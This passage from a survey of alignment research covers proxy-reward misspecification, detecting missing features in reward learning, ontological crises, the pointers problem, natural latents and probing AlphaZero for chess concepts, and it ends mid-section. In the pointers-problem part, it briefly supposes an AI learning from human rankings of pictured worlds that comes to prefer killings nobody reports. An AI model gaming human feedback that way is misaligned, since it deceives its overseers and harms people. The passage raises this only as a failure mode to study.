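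Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, whose squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. If the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and cannot fall below 0, utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the proxy, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The early gain makes the proxy look successful. It also explains why *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this work among proposals to limit how strongly an agent optimises.

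The theorem's weak point is its assumption that all attributes compete for the same resources, so it does not cover cases where an ignored attribute improves along with the proxy. According to the NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a reviewer also questioned how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove guarantees for three remedies:

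- The robot keeps every ignored attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. In the recommender example, however, there is nothing to gain, because revenue and quality can grow only at the expense of the other two. An agent whose state abstraction lacks well-being also has no way to check that well-being stays constant.
- The person replaces the proxy at regular intervals. Against a robot that might ruin an ignored attribute for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can do better by choosing the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. At the start, this yield is 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designer's proxy is the right one until all four reach 5. The person has to notice that moment, and the robot must not change the world faster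 than the person can respond.
- The person combines the two. In each interval the proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest yields, and the robot holds the others constant. If $U$ is concave and $C$ convex, this process converges to the best feasible state.

All three need someone, the person or the robot, to keep track of the attributes that the proxy leaves out.

### Noticing that no available feature fits

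A robot can check whether its features explain a person's input before it learns from that input. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do this by estimating $\beta$ along with the weights, whereas earlier methods usually fixed $\beta$ in advance. The estimate of $\beta$ is high for any weights that make the person look nearly optimal. If the person looks erratic under all weights, $\beta$ is low for all of them, and the robot can ask for clarification or disregard the input.

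In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants had to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it had low confidence in every set of weights.

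With a different starting position, weight did leak. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop, and from such a path the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took a direct path without avoiding the laptop, and adding their demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence.

The hospital example shows why this failure is hard to avoid. The robot can detect a missing feature only from the part of the nurses' behaviour that speed doesn't explain, the term $-2e$. If noise on carpet were exactly 0.3 times speed, a weight of 0.4 on speed would explain every choice the nurses made, and $\beta$ would be high. The method therefore can't detect a missing feature that follows a known one perfectly during training, and in those cases nobody would otherwise suspect a problem.

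Corrections during a task call for a faster estimate. The robot compares the person's push $u$ with the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the penalty on effort. Pushing the cup straight down efficiently brings it closer to the table. Twisting the cup upright may also lower it a little, but very inefficiently, so $\hat\beta$ is low and the robot barely changes the weight on height.

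Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues calibrated this estimate on corrections from 12 people, then ran a study in which another 12 corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the feature participants were trying to correct, it ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour with the new method than with a fixed $\beta$. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as any better at completing the task. This is unsurprising, since a robot that ignores a correction still hasn't learned to hold the cup upright.

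The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a person who doesn't behave as the formula assumes. A robot with a rich set of features can nearly always find weights that fit a single input, so it needs many varied inputs before no set of weights fits them all.

### Teaching the feature directly

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person teaches the robot the missing feature. When the robot's confidence falls below a threshold, it asks for feature traces, which are movements along which the feature should fall from close to 1 to close to 0. To teach "distance from the laptop", the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

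A neural network $\phi_\psi$ learns the feature by comparing pairs of states from the traces, with

$$P(s\text{ ranks above }s')=\frac{e^{\phi_\psi(s)}}{e^{\phi_\psi(s)}+e^{\phi_\psi(s')}}.$$

One trace of 21 states gives 210 ordered pairs, so ten traces of that length give 2,100. Another 90 pairs push the starting points towards one common value and the end points towards another. A few minutes of guidance therefore produce a fairly large training set. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then learns the weight from the correction it couldn't explain before.

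An expert taught a real robot arm six features in this way, including keeping a cup upright and keeping a comfortable distance from a person. In these experiments and in a user study in simulation, the resulting rewards generalised better than rewards learned from demonstrations over the raw state, and required less human input. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer account of the method, adds that participants taught good features and found the procedure intuitive. The networks had trouble when given positions and orientations together, because the two were accidentally correlated, so Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues trained each feature on only one of them.

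The network computes the new feature from the raw state, which here consists of the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the hand. Traces can therefore add a distinction missing from the list of features only if the raw state contains it. A robot without a temperature sensor, for example, couldn't learn a feature for heat from traces.

### Asking about neglected features

A robot may have the right feature and still learn the wrong weight for it, because the person demonstrating the task was focused on something else. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may carry it past a laptop at a different distance each time. From these demonstrations alone, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

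Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to infer which features a person neglected. Neglected features vary much more between demonstrations than features the person controls on purpose. The robot compares each feature's variance with its variance in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator did or did not pursue it. It then names the features that were probably neglected, asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind, and relies mainly on the new demonstrations to learn the features' weights.

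In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, combining an explanation with special weighting of the demonstrations that followed raised the learned reward by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without an explanation lowered it by 0.018, and showing participants what the robot had learned lowered it by 0.016. Most of the advantage came from the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, and when all three groups of demonstrations were weighted, the differences between them were not significant. The explanation still matters, because without it there is no reason to assume that a person attended to a particular feature.

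Later in the year, the same team replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot discards its beliefs about the neglected features, keeps its beliefs about the others, and picks the pairs of movements it expects to learn the most from comparing. In simulation, this improved the learned reward by 13% over standard active learning after five questions. In a study with 12 people, the revised beliefs and an explanation of what to look for each helped, and combining them helped more.

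Explanations can also lower the robot's performance. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few explained questions and then declined. The simulated person compared the movements only on the named feature, so the answers contained no information about how to trade it off against the other features.

Neither method can find a feature outside its list of candidates. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, and the robot then computes a variance for each remaining feature. The hospital robot might ask the nurses about speed but never about noise, which isn't on its list. In the study of comparisons, the researchers told the robot which features were neglected, so the results don't include the errors it would make in identifying those features itself.

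### When the demonstrator has the simpler model

Reward learning can also go wrong when the person lacks a distinction that the robot has. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice assumes the building is locked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows the building is unlocked, and assumes Alice knows too, concludes that she prefers fast food.

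Their account builds on value-guided construal, a theory by Ho and colleagues (2022) of how people plan. To save effort, people plan with a construal, a simplified model of the situation that leaves out some of its details. The observer should therefore infer the reward $R$ together with the transition model $\tilde T$ that the person is using, given the observed path $\zeta$:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T).$$

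Rane and colleagues call this inverse construal. Suppose an observer sees Alice in three towns. In the first, the bakery is on the open street and Alice goes there. In the other two, the bakery is in a closed courtyard and Alice gets fast food. Assume that people who think they can reach both places go to their favourite nine times in ten, and that people who think they can reach only one always go there.

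| Alice prefers | Knows about the shortcuts | Probability of the three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | $0.9\times0.1\times0.1=0.009$ |
| Bakery | No | $0.9\times1\times1=0.9$ |
| Fast food | Yes | $0.1\times0.9\times0.9=0.081$ |
| Fast food | No | $0.1\times1\times1=0.1$ |

An observer who considers only the rows with "yes" is 90% sure that Alice prefers fast food. An observer who considers all four rows, and treats them as equally likely beforehand, is 83% sure that she prefers the bakery. Without the evidence from the first of the three towns, that probability would be only 36%.

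Rane and colleagues ran both standard and joint inference on simulated paths through three small mazes with easily missed shortcuts. Both methods worked when the demonstrator knew the shortcuts. When the demonstrator didn't know them and preferred the goal behind them, standard inference gave the wrong answer with high confidence, while joint inference gave the right one.

The researchers then showed replays of the same paths to 100 people and asked what each demonstrator preferred and whether the demonstrator had noticed the shortcuts. In the hard case, 70% got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. The correlation with people's judgements of preference was 0.97 for joint inference and 0.76 for standard inference, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

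A bound limits how much value the observer can lose by ignoring construals. If each method learns a policy from the inferred reward, the values of the two policies in the true environment differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the reward, and $D$ measures how far the person's construal departs from the true environment. $D$ is the maximum, over all states and actions, of the sum of the absolute differences between the true and construed probabilities of each next state.

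For $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is $90D$. If a person mistakes an open door for a wall, $D$ takes its maximum value of 2 and the bound is 180, although no two policies can differ by more than 20. The bound therefore can't be tight for mismatches this large, although Rane and colleagues describe it as tight. It is informative only for small errors about the world, which don't include overlooking a shortcut.

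Joint inference also needs a list of possible construals. For the mazes, the researchers wrote two by hand. An observer whose own state abstraction treats locked and unlocked buildings alike couldn't form the hypothesis that explains Alice's behaviour.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) generalize this in *Concept Alignment*, arguing that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values. A young child who thinks a taller glass always holds more juice will struggle to agree with an adult on a fair share, even if both want to be fair. The thesis is plausible for concepts that the value depends on, but the hospital example suggests that it is too strong in general. The robot can serve the nurses without a concept of noise if it knows which floor it is on. It needs to make enough distinctions to rank its options as the nurses would, but these can differ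 from the distinctions the nurses make.

### When no reward suits both models

A designer who writes the reward by hand can also be mistaken about the world. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat the reward as a means of meeting the designer's expectations, such as "visit this state" or "never enter that one". They express these expectations as limits on how often the agent visits certain states. The designer picks a reward whose optimal policy meets the expectations in their own model of the task. The reward is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the agent's model fails to meet one of them.

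They prove that in some cases every reward that works in the person's model is misspecified in the robot's. In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the person has mixed up which switch does which. A reward that leads to the safe state in the person's model therefore makes the robot press the wrong switch.

That example depends on rewards being assigned to a state and an action. Because the agent can't act in the end states, the designer can reward only pressing a switch. If the reward could depend on the state the agent reaches, a reward of 1 for arriving at the safe state would work in both models.

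The theorem doesn't depend on this detail, though. Suppose a courier expects a robot to deliver at least half of all parcels and break at most 10%. The robot returns any parcel that it neither delivers nor breaks.

| | Courier's model: delivered / broken | Robot's model: delivered / broken |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 80% / 10% | 85% / 15% |
| Drive slowly | 40% / 0% | 50% / 10% |

Only fast driving meets the expectations in the courier's model, and only slow driving meets them in the robot's. Let the reward be $d$ for a delivery, $-c$ for a breakage and 0 for a return. Fast driving has the higher expected reward in the courier's model if $0.8d-0.1c>0.4d$, or $c<4d$. Slow driving has the higher expected reward in the robot's model if $0.5d-0.1c>0.85d-0.15c$, or $c>7d$. No positive $d$ satisfies both inequalities. A positive reward for breakages could satisfy both, but not if the robot can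 also smash every parcel on purpose, because it would then do that.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that in such cases it makes no sense to search for the person's one true reward. This rules out inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which treats the designer's reward as evidence about a true reward that should also hold in new environments. The person's expectations carry over from one model to the other, so Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm works backwards from the stated reward to the expectations that could have led someone to choose it, and asks the person about them.

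A robot can check an expectation only if its states distinguish the situations the expectation refers to. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume this, since each robot state in their framework corresponds to one state in the person's model, which is usually the coarser of the two. A robot that cannot tell a broken parcel from an intact one falls outside this framework. Even if it knew exactly what the courier expects, it might be unable to tell whether a policy meets the limit on breakages.

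## What happens to a goal when the agent's concepts change

An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties its model uses to describe the world. A goal over an ontology is a function $U:O_0\to\mathbb R$ that assigns a number to every state in $O_0$, the model's set of states. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, whose states are $O_1$, then $U$ is not defined for any of the new states. The agent has to translate its goal before it can plan again. Peter de Blanc named this an ontological crisis.

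### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a wiki article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of an agent meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. This goal looks easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the example, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent's model gives each atom a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The programmers tell the agent to count the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four type-6 atoms.

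Experiments then lead the agent to a model made up of protons, neutrons and electrons. This model has no type-6 objects, so the count is zero whatever the agent does. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would count those nuclei instead. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and gives no formula for it.

Without rebinding, the agent may behave very strangely. Suppose it still gives a probability $p$ of one in a million to a universe made of indivisible atoms. In the nuclear universe every action scores zero, so the expected utilities of two actions $a$ and $b$ differ by

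$$p\,[U(a)-U(b)],$$

where $U$ is the amount of diamond each action would produce in the atomic universe. The size of $p$ doesn't affect which action is better. The agent therefore acts as if it were certain to live in the atomic universe, perhaps one where a giant computer made of atoms simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to its camera.

Rebinding also raises questions that did not arise under the old concepts. One is whether carbon-14 counts toward the goal, since it has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. Arbital compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who cares about people faces that question after learning that minds consist of parts and that chimpanzees have only some of them.

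A real agent would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics, because it could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time. It could ask its programmers what to do, but only if its concept of a programmer still worked after the change. In comments on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that this difficulty arises only when designers write goals directly in terms of a model's parts, which nobody should do anyway. If the agent learned from experience what "programmer" refers to, it can use the same method to find programmers in its new model. This is a good answer for typical cases, but it helps less with carbon-14, because examples chosen without isotopes in mind may be consistent with either including or excluding it.

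### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* proposes a way to carry a goal across automatically, for models with finitely many states:

1. Write both models as matrices. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix $A$ holds the probability of each sensor reading in each state.
2. Look for a map $\phi$ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a map $\chi$ in the other direction.
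3. Score the two maps by how well each model can simulate the other. To predict an action in the new model by way of the old one, the agent applies $\phi$, then $T_0^x$, then $\chi$. The result should be close to $T_1^x$.
4. Start from random maps and keep making small changes that improve the score.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that $\phi$ assigns to it.

The score, which should be as low as possible, is

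$$\sum_x\Bigl[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\chi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\chi)\Bigr]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\chi).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over states. It measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they are identical. (The printed formula also translates the sensor readings from one model to the other, but the matrices don't fit together that way, and de Blanc's explanation omits this step.) The idea is a soft version of bisimulation, applied to two models instead of two states.

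In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs gave this $\phi$:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
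| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

Other goals translate less well. Suppose the agent's goal had been the third cell. In the old corridor, that cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, the third cell is two steps from the left end, and the fourth is one step from the right end. Their translated utilities are 0.496 and 1, so the agent goes to the fourth. If the owner had chosen the old cell because a charger stands two steps from the left end, the agent goes to the wrong cell. The procedure compares only how the models behave, so the owner's reason can't affect the result.

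De Blanc notes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the middle cell of the new corridor maps back to itself only 28% of the time.

The maps also need not be unique. The search found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves. More computing power could help the search find better maps, but sometimes more than one map has the best possible score. Suppose a robot can be in either of two rooms that look alike, and it can stay or move to the other room. Its goal is to be in room 1, and its new model is identical to its old one. A map that sends each room to itself has a perfect score, but so does a map that swaps the rooms, which changes the goal to being in room 2. The rooms' names can't be used to choose between the maps, because de Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of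 the models. A memory of which room the robot was in when it changed models would identify the right map, but the score doesn't use that information.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors, actions and time steps stay the same.

### Concepts that split, cross or vanish

How much of a goal carries over depends on how the new states relate to the old ones. The simplest change is a refinement, in which every new state falls within exactly one old state. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published with Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), outlines an agent that allows only changes of this kind. It has a simple model that never changes, and every more detailed model it considers comes with a map $\iota$ back to the simple one. The reward function $r$ is defined on the simple model's states, and a detailed state $s$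 gets the reward $r(\iota(s))$. The goal therefore always has a definite translation, in which detailed states that map to the same simple state get the same reward.

Even a definite translation may not be what the owner wants. If the kitchen robot gets a thermometer, the state "full" splits into "full and hot" and "full and cool". Both inherit the old reward of 0.5, so the robot still ignores the heat. Under this rule, no newly discovered difference affects the reward. The rule also doesn't assign a reward to a new state that fits none of the old ones. A chimpanzee might be such a case if the old model contained only typical people and things that are clearly not people.

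The categories in a new ontology can also partly overlap the old ones, rather than subdividing or merging them. *Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) describes a game on a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white. One agent scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. Another scores a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the four-by-four centre. Harwood expects that if both agents have to keep their programs short, the first will use the categories "top" and "bottom" and the second will use "rim" and "centre".

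Suppose an agent with the first goal now describes squares only as rim or centre. The goal treats squares within each category differently, so it has no exact translation. The best substitute is to average the goal over each category, but the top half contains ten of the rim's twenty squares and eight of the centre's sixteen. Every square therefore scores half a point on average whether it is black or white, so the substitute favours neither colour. The agent can avoid this by keeping both sets of categories, which gives four regions such as "top rim". Each goal treats all squares within a region alike, but the agent can use these regions only if it still receives the information that separates top from bottom.

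Finally, a concept may turn out to refer to nothing. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, an accurate model has only states without them, and the goal gives all those states the same value. The reward is then constant on every fibre, so the condition holds, but the agent has no preference left. The fibres don't determine whether the person would be content to drop the goal or would now care about something related, such as the memory of the dead.

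It isn't always clear whether a concept has been refined or the thing it described has turned out not to exist. Someone who thinks carbon atoms turned out to have parts will say the concept was refined. But if being indivisible was part of what "atom" meant, then carbon atoms turned out not to exist.

### The pointers problem

The same difficulty arises when a person and an AI have different models of the world. Wentworth calls it the pointers problem, the problem of identifying what in the world, or in the AI's model, corresponds to the variables in the person's model.

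People care about things like trees, cars and friends, which they infer from what they see and hear. In a person's model of the world, these are latent variables, which explain observations but aren't themselves observed. But people care about the actual things, not their estimates of them. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is happy, and never find out. People also had such hopes long before anyone knew about quantum fields, so the hopes don't seem to be functions of the world's complete physical state.

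An AI trying to help a person may predict badly if it uses the person's model of the world, but if it uses its own, that model may lack the variables in the person's goal. Asking the person doesn't solve the problem. If an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, the person ranks the worlds with mass graves in the news lowest, and the AI may learn to prefer killings that nobody reports. Observing the person's behaviour doesn't solve it either, because their choices can't show how much they value the happiness of strangers those choices never affect.

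Wentworth is more hopeful about the concept of a tree than about the concept of a ghost. Examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model could discover the pattern. The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this to the claim that many different kinds of mind in the same environment will come to use the same high-level concepts.

### When two agents' concepts must translate

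*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which one agent can be sure its concept is translatable. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Both models assign the same probability to every combination of values for $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent also has a latent variable that mediates between the observations, which means that once the variable's value is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.

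Alice's latent is natural if it is also redundant, meaning that it can be determined from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. By the theorem, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

For example, suppose two cameras photograph the same traffic light at the same moment, and each adds its own random noise. The light's colour is a natural latent because it explains everything the photographs have in common and can be determined from either one. Bob's latent may contain much more, such as all the noise in the first photograph, but it must contain the colour.

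Given any value of Bob's latent, the two photographs are independent. Alice can compute the colour from either one and always gets the same answer. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Bob's latent determines the colour. The converse assumes that Alice's latent is a function of every latent that makes the photographs independent. Bob could use the first photograph, $X_1$, as his latent, because the photographs are independent once $X_1$ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have used the second photograph, $X_2$, so Alice's latent can be computed from either photograph and is therefore redundant.

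The theorem matters for goals because if Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, any reward she defines over her latent is the same in all states where Bob's latent has the same value. Bob's model can therefore express her goal, even if Bob thinks about the world in completely different terms.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and the theorem then holds with a small error. For example, you can estimate the temperature of a gas well, but not exactly, from one small part of it. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the theorem's error for two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Alice's concept is whether most of the first batch were heads. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about this. Any latent that makes the batches independent then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept.

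Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, meaning no variable that can be computed from either observation alone and also explains the correlation between them. Suppose two sensors each read 0 or 1 equally often and agree 90% of the time. Because all four combinations of readings can occur, only a constant can always be computed from either sensor, and a constant doesn't explain why they usually agree. Alice might use the first sensor's reading as her latent and Bob the second's. Knowing one latent would then leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, so there is no exact translation between them.

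A looser definition allows the latent to be partly random, as long as knowing either observation leaves the other with almost nothing to add about the latent. Lorell (2026), in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, used AI systems to prove that this makes little difference in principle: if some latent meets the looser definition with a small total error, another meets the strict one with an error larger by at most a fixed factor. The proof replaced a faulty one from 2025 and has been verified with the proof checker Lean. The factor was 1,771 at first, and others soon reduced it to 96. A factor of 96 could still turn an error of 0.01 bits into 0.96 bits, nearly the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2.

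### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but an agent usually changes its ontology because the new one predicts better. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows how badly the result can fail without exact agreement. A channel carries a million random bits. One agent is almost sure the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$. By the usual measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. Each agent has a latent that is natural to within about a billionth of a bit, but the first agent's latent contains a million bits and the second's contains none.

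A commenter replied that this is how it should be, since a single decisive experiment can rightly change scientists' concepts. Even if that is right, a goal that depends on the old concepts still needs a translation. Wentworth and Lorell found one way of constructing latents that limits the mismatch, though the limit gets weaker as the number of observations grows. The original theorem can still apply to part of the world. The diamond maximiser's old and new models differ on radioactivity but may match on the two halves of a crystal, which could be enough to carry over a rough concept of diamond.

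The agents must also divide the world into the same two parts. Suppose Bob's two parts are the first photograph and the noise from the second. He loses no information, because the colour is in the first photograph. But his two parts are independent, so the only natural latent between them is a constant, not the colour.

For human values, the largest gap is that nobody has shown that the concepts people care about are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) points out that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, coins, dogs and trees as examples, and rarely deals with friendship, loyalty or goodness. One commenter there doubts that even "chair" qualifies, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats are united by being things one person can sit on. Another notes that calling an act dishonest partly expresses disapproval, which makes it hard to decide whether an ambush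 in war is dishonest. Even when a concept is natural, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it.

Harwood rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis itself. Agents with different sensors, environments, memory limits or goals will form different concepts, as in the grid game. If the hypothesis applies only to agents that are alike in all these ways, it is nearly trivial.

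In a comment on the post, Wentworth agreed that the environments must be similar but disagreed with the rest. He said it would count against the hypothesis if highly capable agents with different goals failed to converge. But the agents have to be good at many things, and weaker ones may use only some of the natural concepts. People can't see radio waves, for example, but they found the concept useful once they became more capable. This answers the objection from the grid game, where each agent has only one task, and it fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues that competence at many goals requires an accurate world model. It doesn't show that agents would learn a concept that matters to people but is useful for little else.

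### Can a translator extend our concepts without knowing our values?

Automated ontology identification is the attempt to find human concepts inside an AI's model from a limited set of labelled examples. Suppose people answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" for cases they can easily check. A program then searches for a way to read the answer from the AI's internal computations. The method it finds must be safe, meaning it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and useful, meaning it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't check.

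A program that always meets both requirements can apparently be used repeatedly. Its new "yes" answers are reliable, so they can serve as additional examples in the next round. If every round adds something, the process stops only when it has covered every case. A small set of answers about ordinary situations would then determine how the concept applies to situations nobody has imagined.

The right way to extend a concept can depend on what people want from it. Imagine that surgery turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog will starve because its body can't use ordinary food. Most owners wouldn't call this dog healthy, but a mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. The program's examples were all factual answers about ordinary dogs and diamonds, so it is unclear how it would learn that mirroring matters for one and not for the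 other.

This argument doesn't prove impossibility. It assumes that in every round, someone can train a model whose computations contain what the next step requires. And progress in every round doesn't guarantee full coverage when there are infinitely many cases. If the examples cover half the cases and the rounds add 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total never exceeds 70%.

One could also let the program answer "unclear". An AI that has to protect a diamond can then choose plans that keep it whole and in the vault, without needing to know whether diamond dust counts as a diamond. This is a sensible way to use such a translator, but the program has to recognise which cases are unclear. An owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing wrong with the mirrored dog, and the owner's examples would give the program no more reason to suspect mirroring the dog than turning it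 around.

If the concept is a natural latent, the agent can get the missing information from the world. A few examples are enough to indicate which pattern people mean, and that pattern determines how the concept applies to new cases. This could work for "tree" or "temperature". But "healthy", as the owner uses it, includes being able to live on the available food, and a program with information only about which of the dog's organs work would have to get that requirement from the owner.

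## Which concepts appear in agents trained on games and control

Games are a good place to test whether a trained network has formed a particular human concept, because a program can work out from the position whether, say, a queen is under attack. The usual test is a linear probe. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, define a concept as any function $c$ that gives each position a number. They feed many positions to the network, record the activations $z_n$ of one layer, and find the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

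$$\frac1N\sum_n\bigl(w^\top z_n+b-c_n\bigr)^2+\lambda\bigl(\|w\|_1+|b|\bigr).$$

The last term keeps most weights at zero, so that the probe can't do much computation of its own. The probe's score on new positions, $r^2$, is 1 if it predicts the concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.

A probe's score means little without a comparison. Each layer is a function of the position, so it can't contain information that the position lacks, but it can make that information easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw position and measure how much better it does on the network's activations. They also train probes to predict random numbers, to check that a probe can't fit arbitrary targets.

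A probe that passes these checks still doesn't show that the agent uses the concept. The network may represent something else that usually correlates with the concept, or later layers may not use the information. Researchers can test this by changing the activations as if the concept had a different value, running the rest of the network, and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. Since any large change may disrupt behaviour, they use a random change of the same size as a baseline. If the behaviour doesn't change as expected, the result is harder to interpret, because the edited activations may be unlike any that occur in normal play.

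### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search then looks further ahead. McGrath and colleagues probed 20 layers of the network over a million training steps. They looked for the concepts that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate positions, and for 116 others such as pins and forks.

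Many of these concepts became readable during training. At first, probes could predict almost nothing about Stockfish's overall score for a position, but their $r^2$ began to rise after 16,000 steps and exceeded 0.75 in the later layers by 64,000. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Predictions for many concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

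McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from the human concepts. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, began to matter at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. Before seeing these results, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between versions of the network. He thought the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged material, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety. This agreement suggests the concepts mattered for how AlphaZero played, but all the evidence is correlational.

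The concepts that probes failed to read mostly involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This may be partly because the probes were trained with a penalty on weights, and a concept involving many pawns may need many weights. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept. Threats and differences in piece count were most readable in early layers and much less readable in later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or encode it in a more complicated way. A reward computed as a weighted sum of the final layer's activations might therefore be unable to express a goal that a weighted sum of an earlier layer's activations could.

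AlphaZero also has concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for them in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* by looking for directions in the network's activations that explain why it chooses one sequence of moves over another. They kept a direction only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI could learn to use it. They then showed example positions to four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

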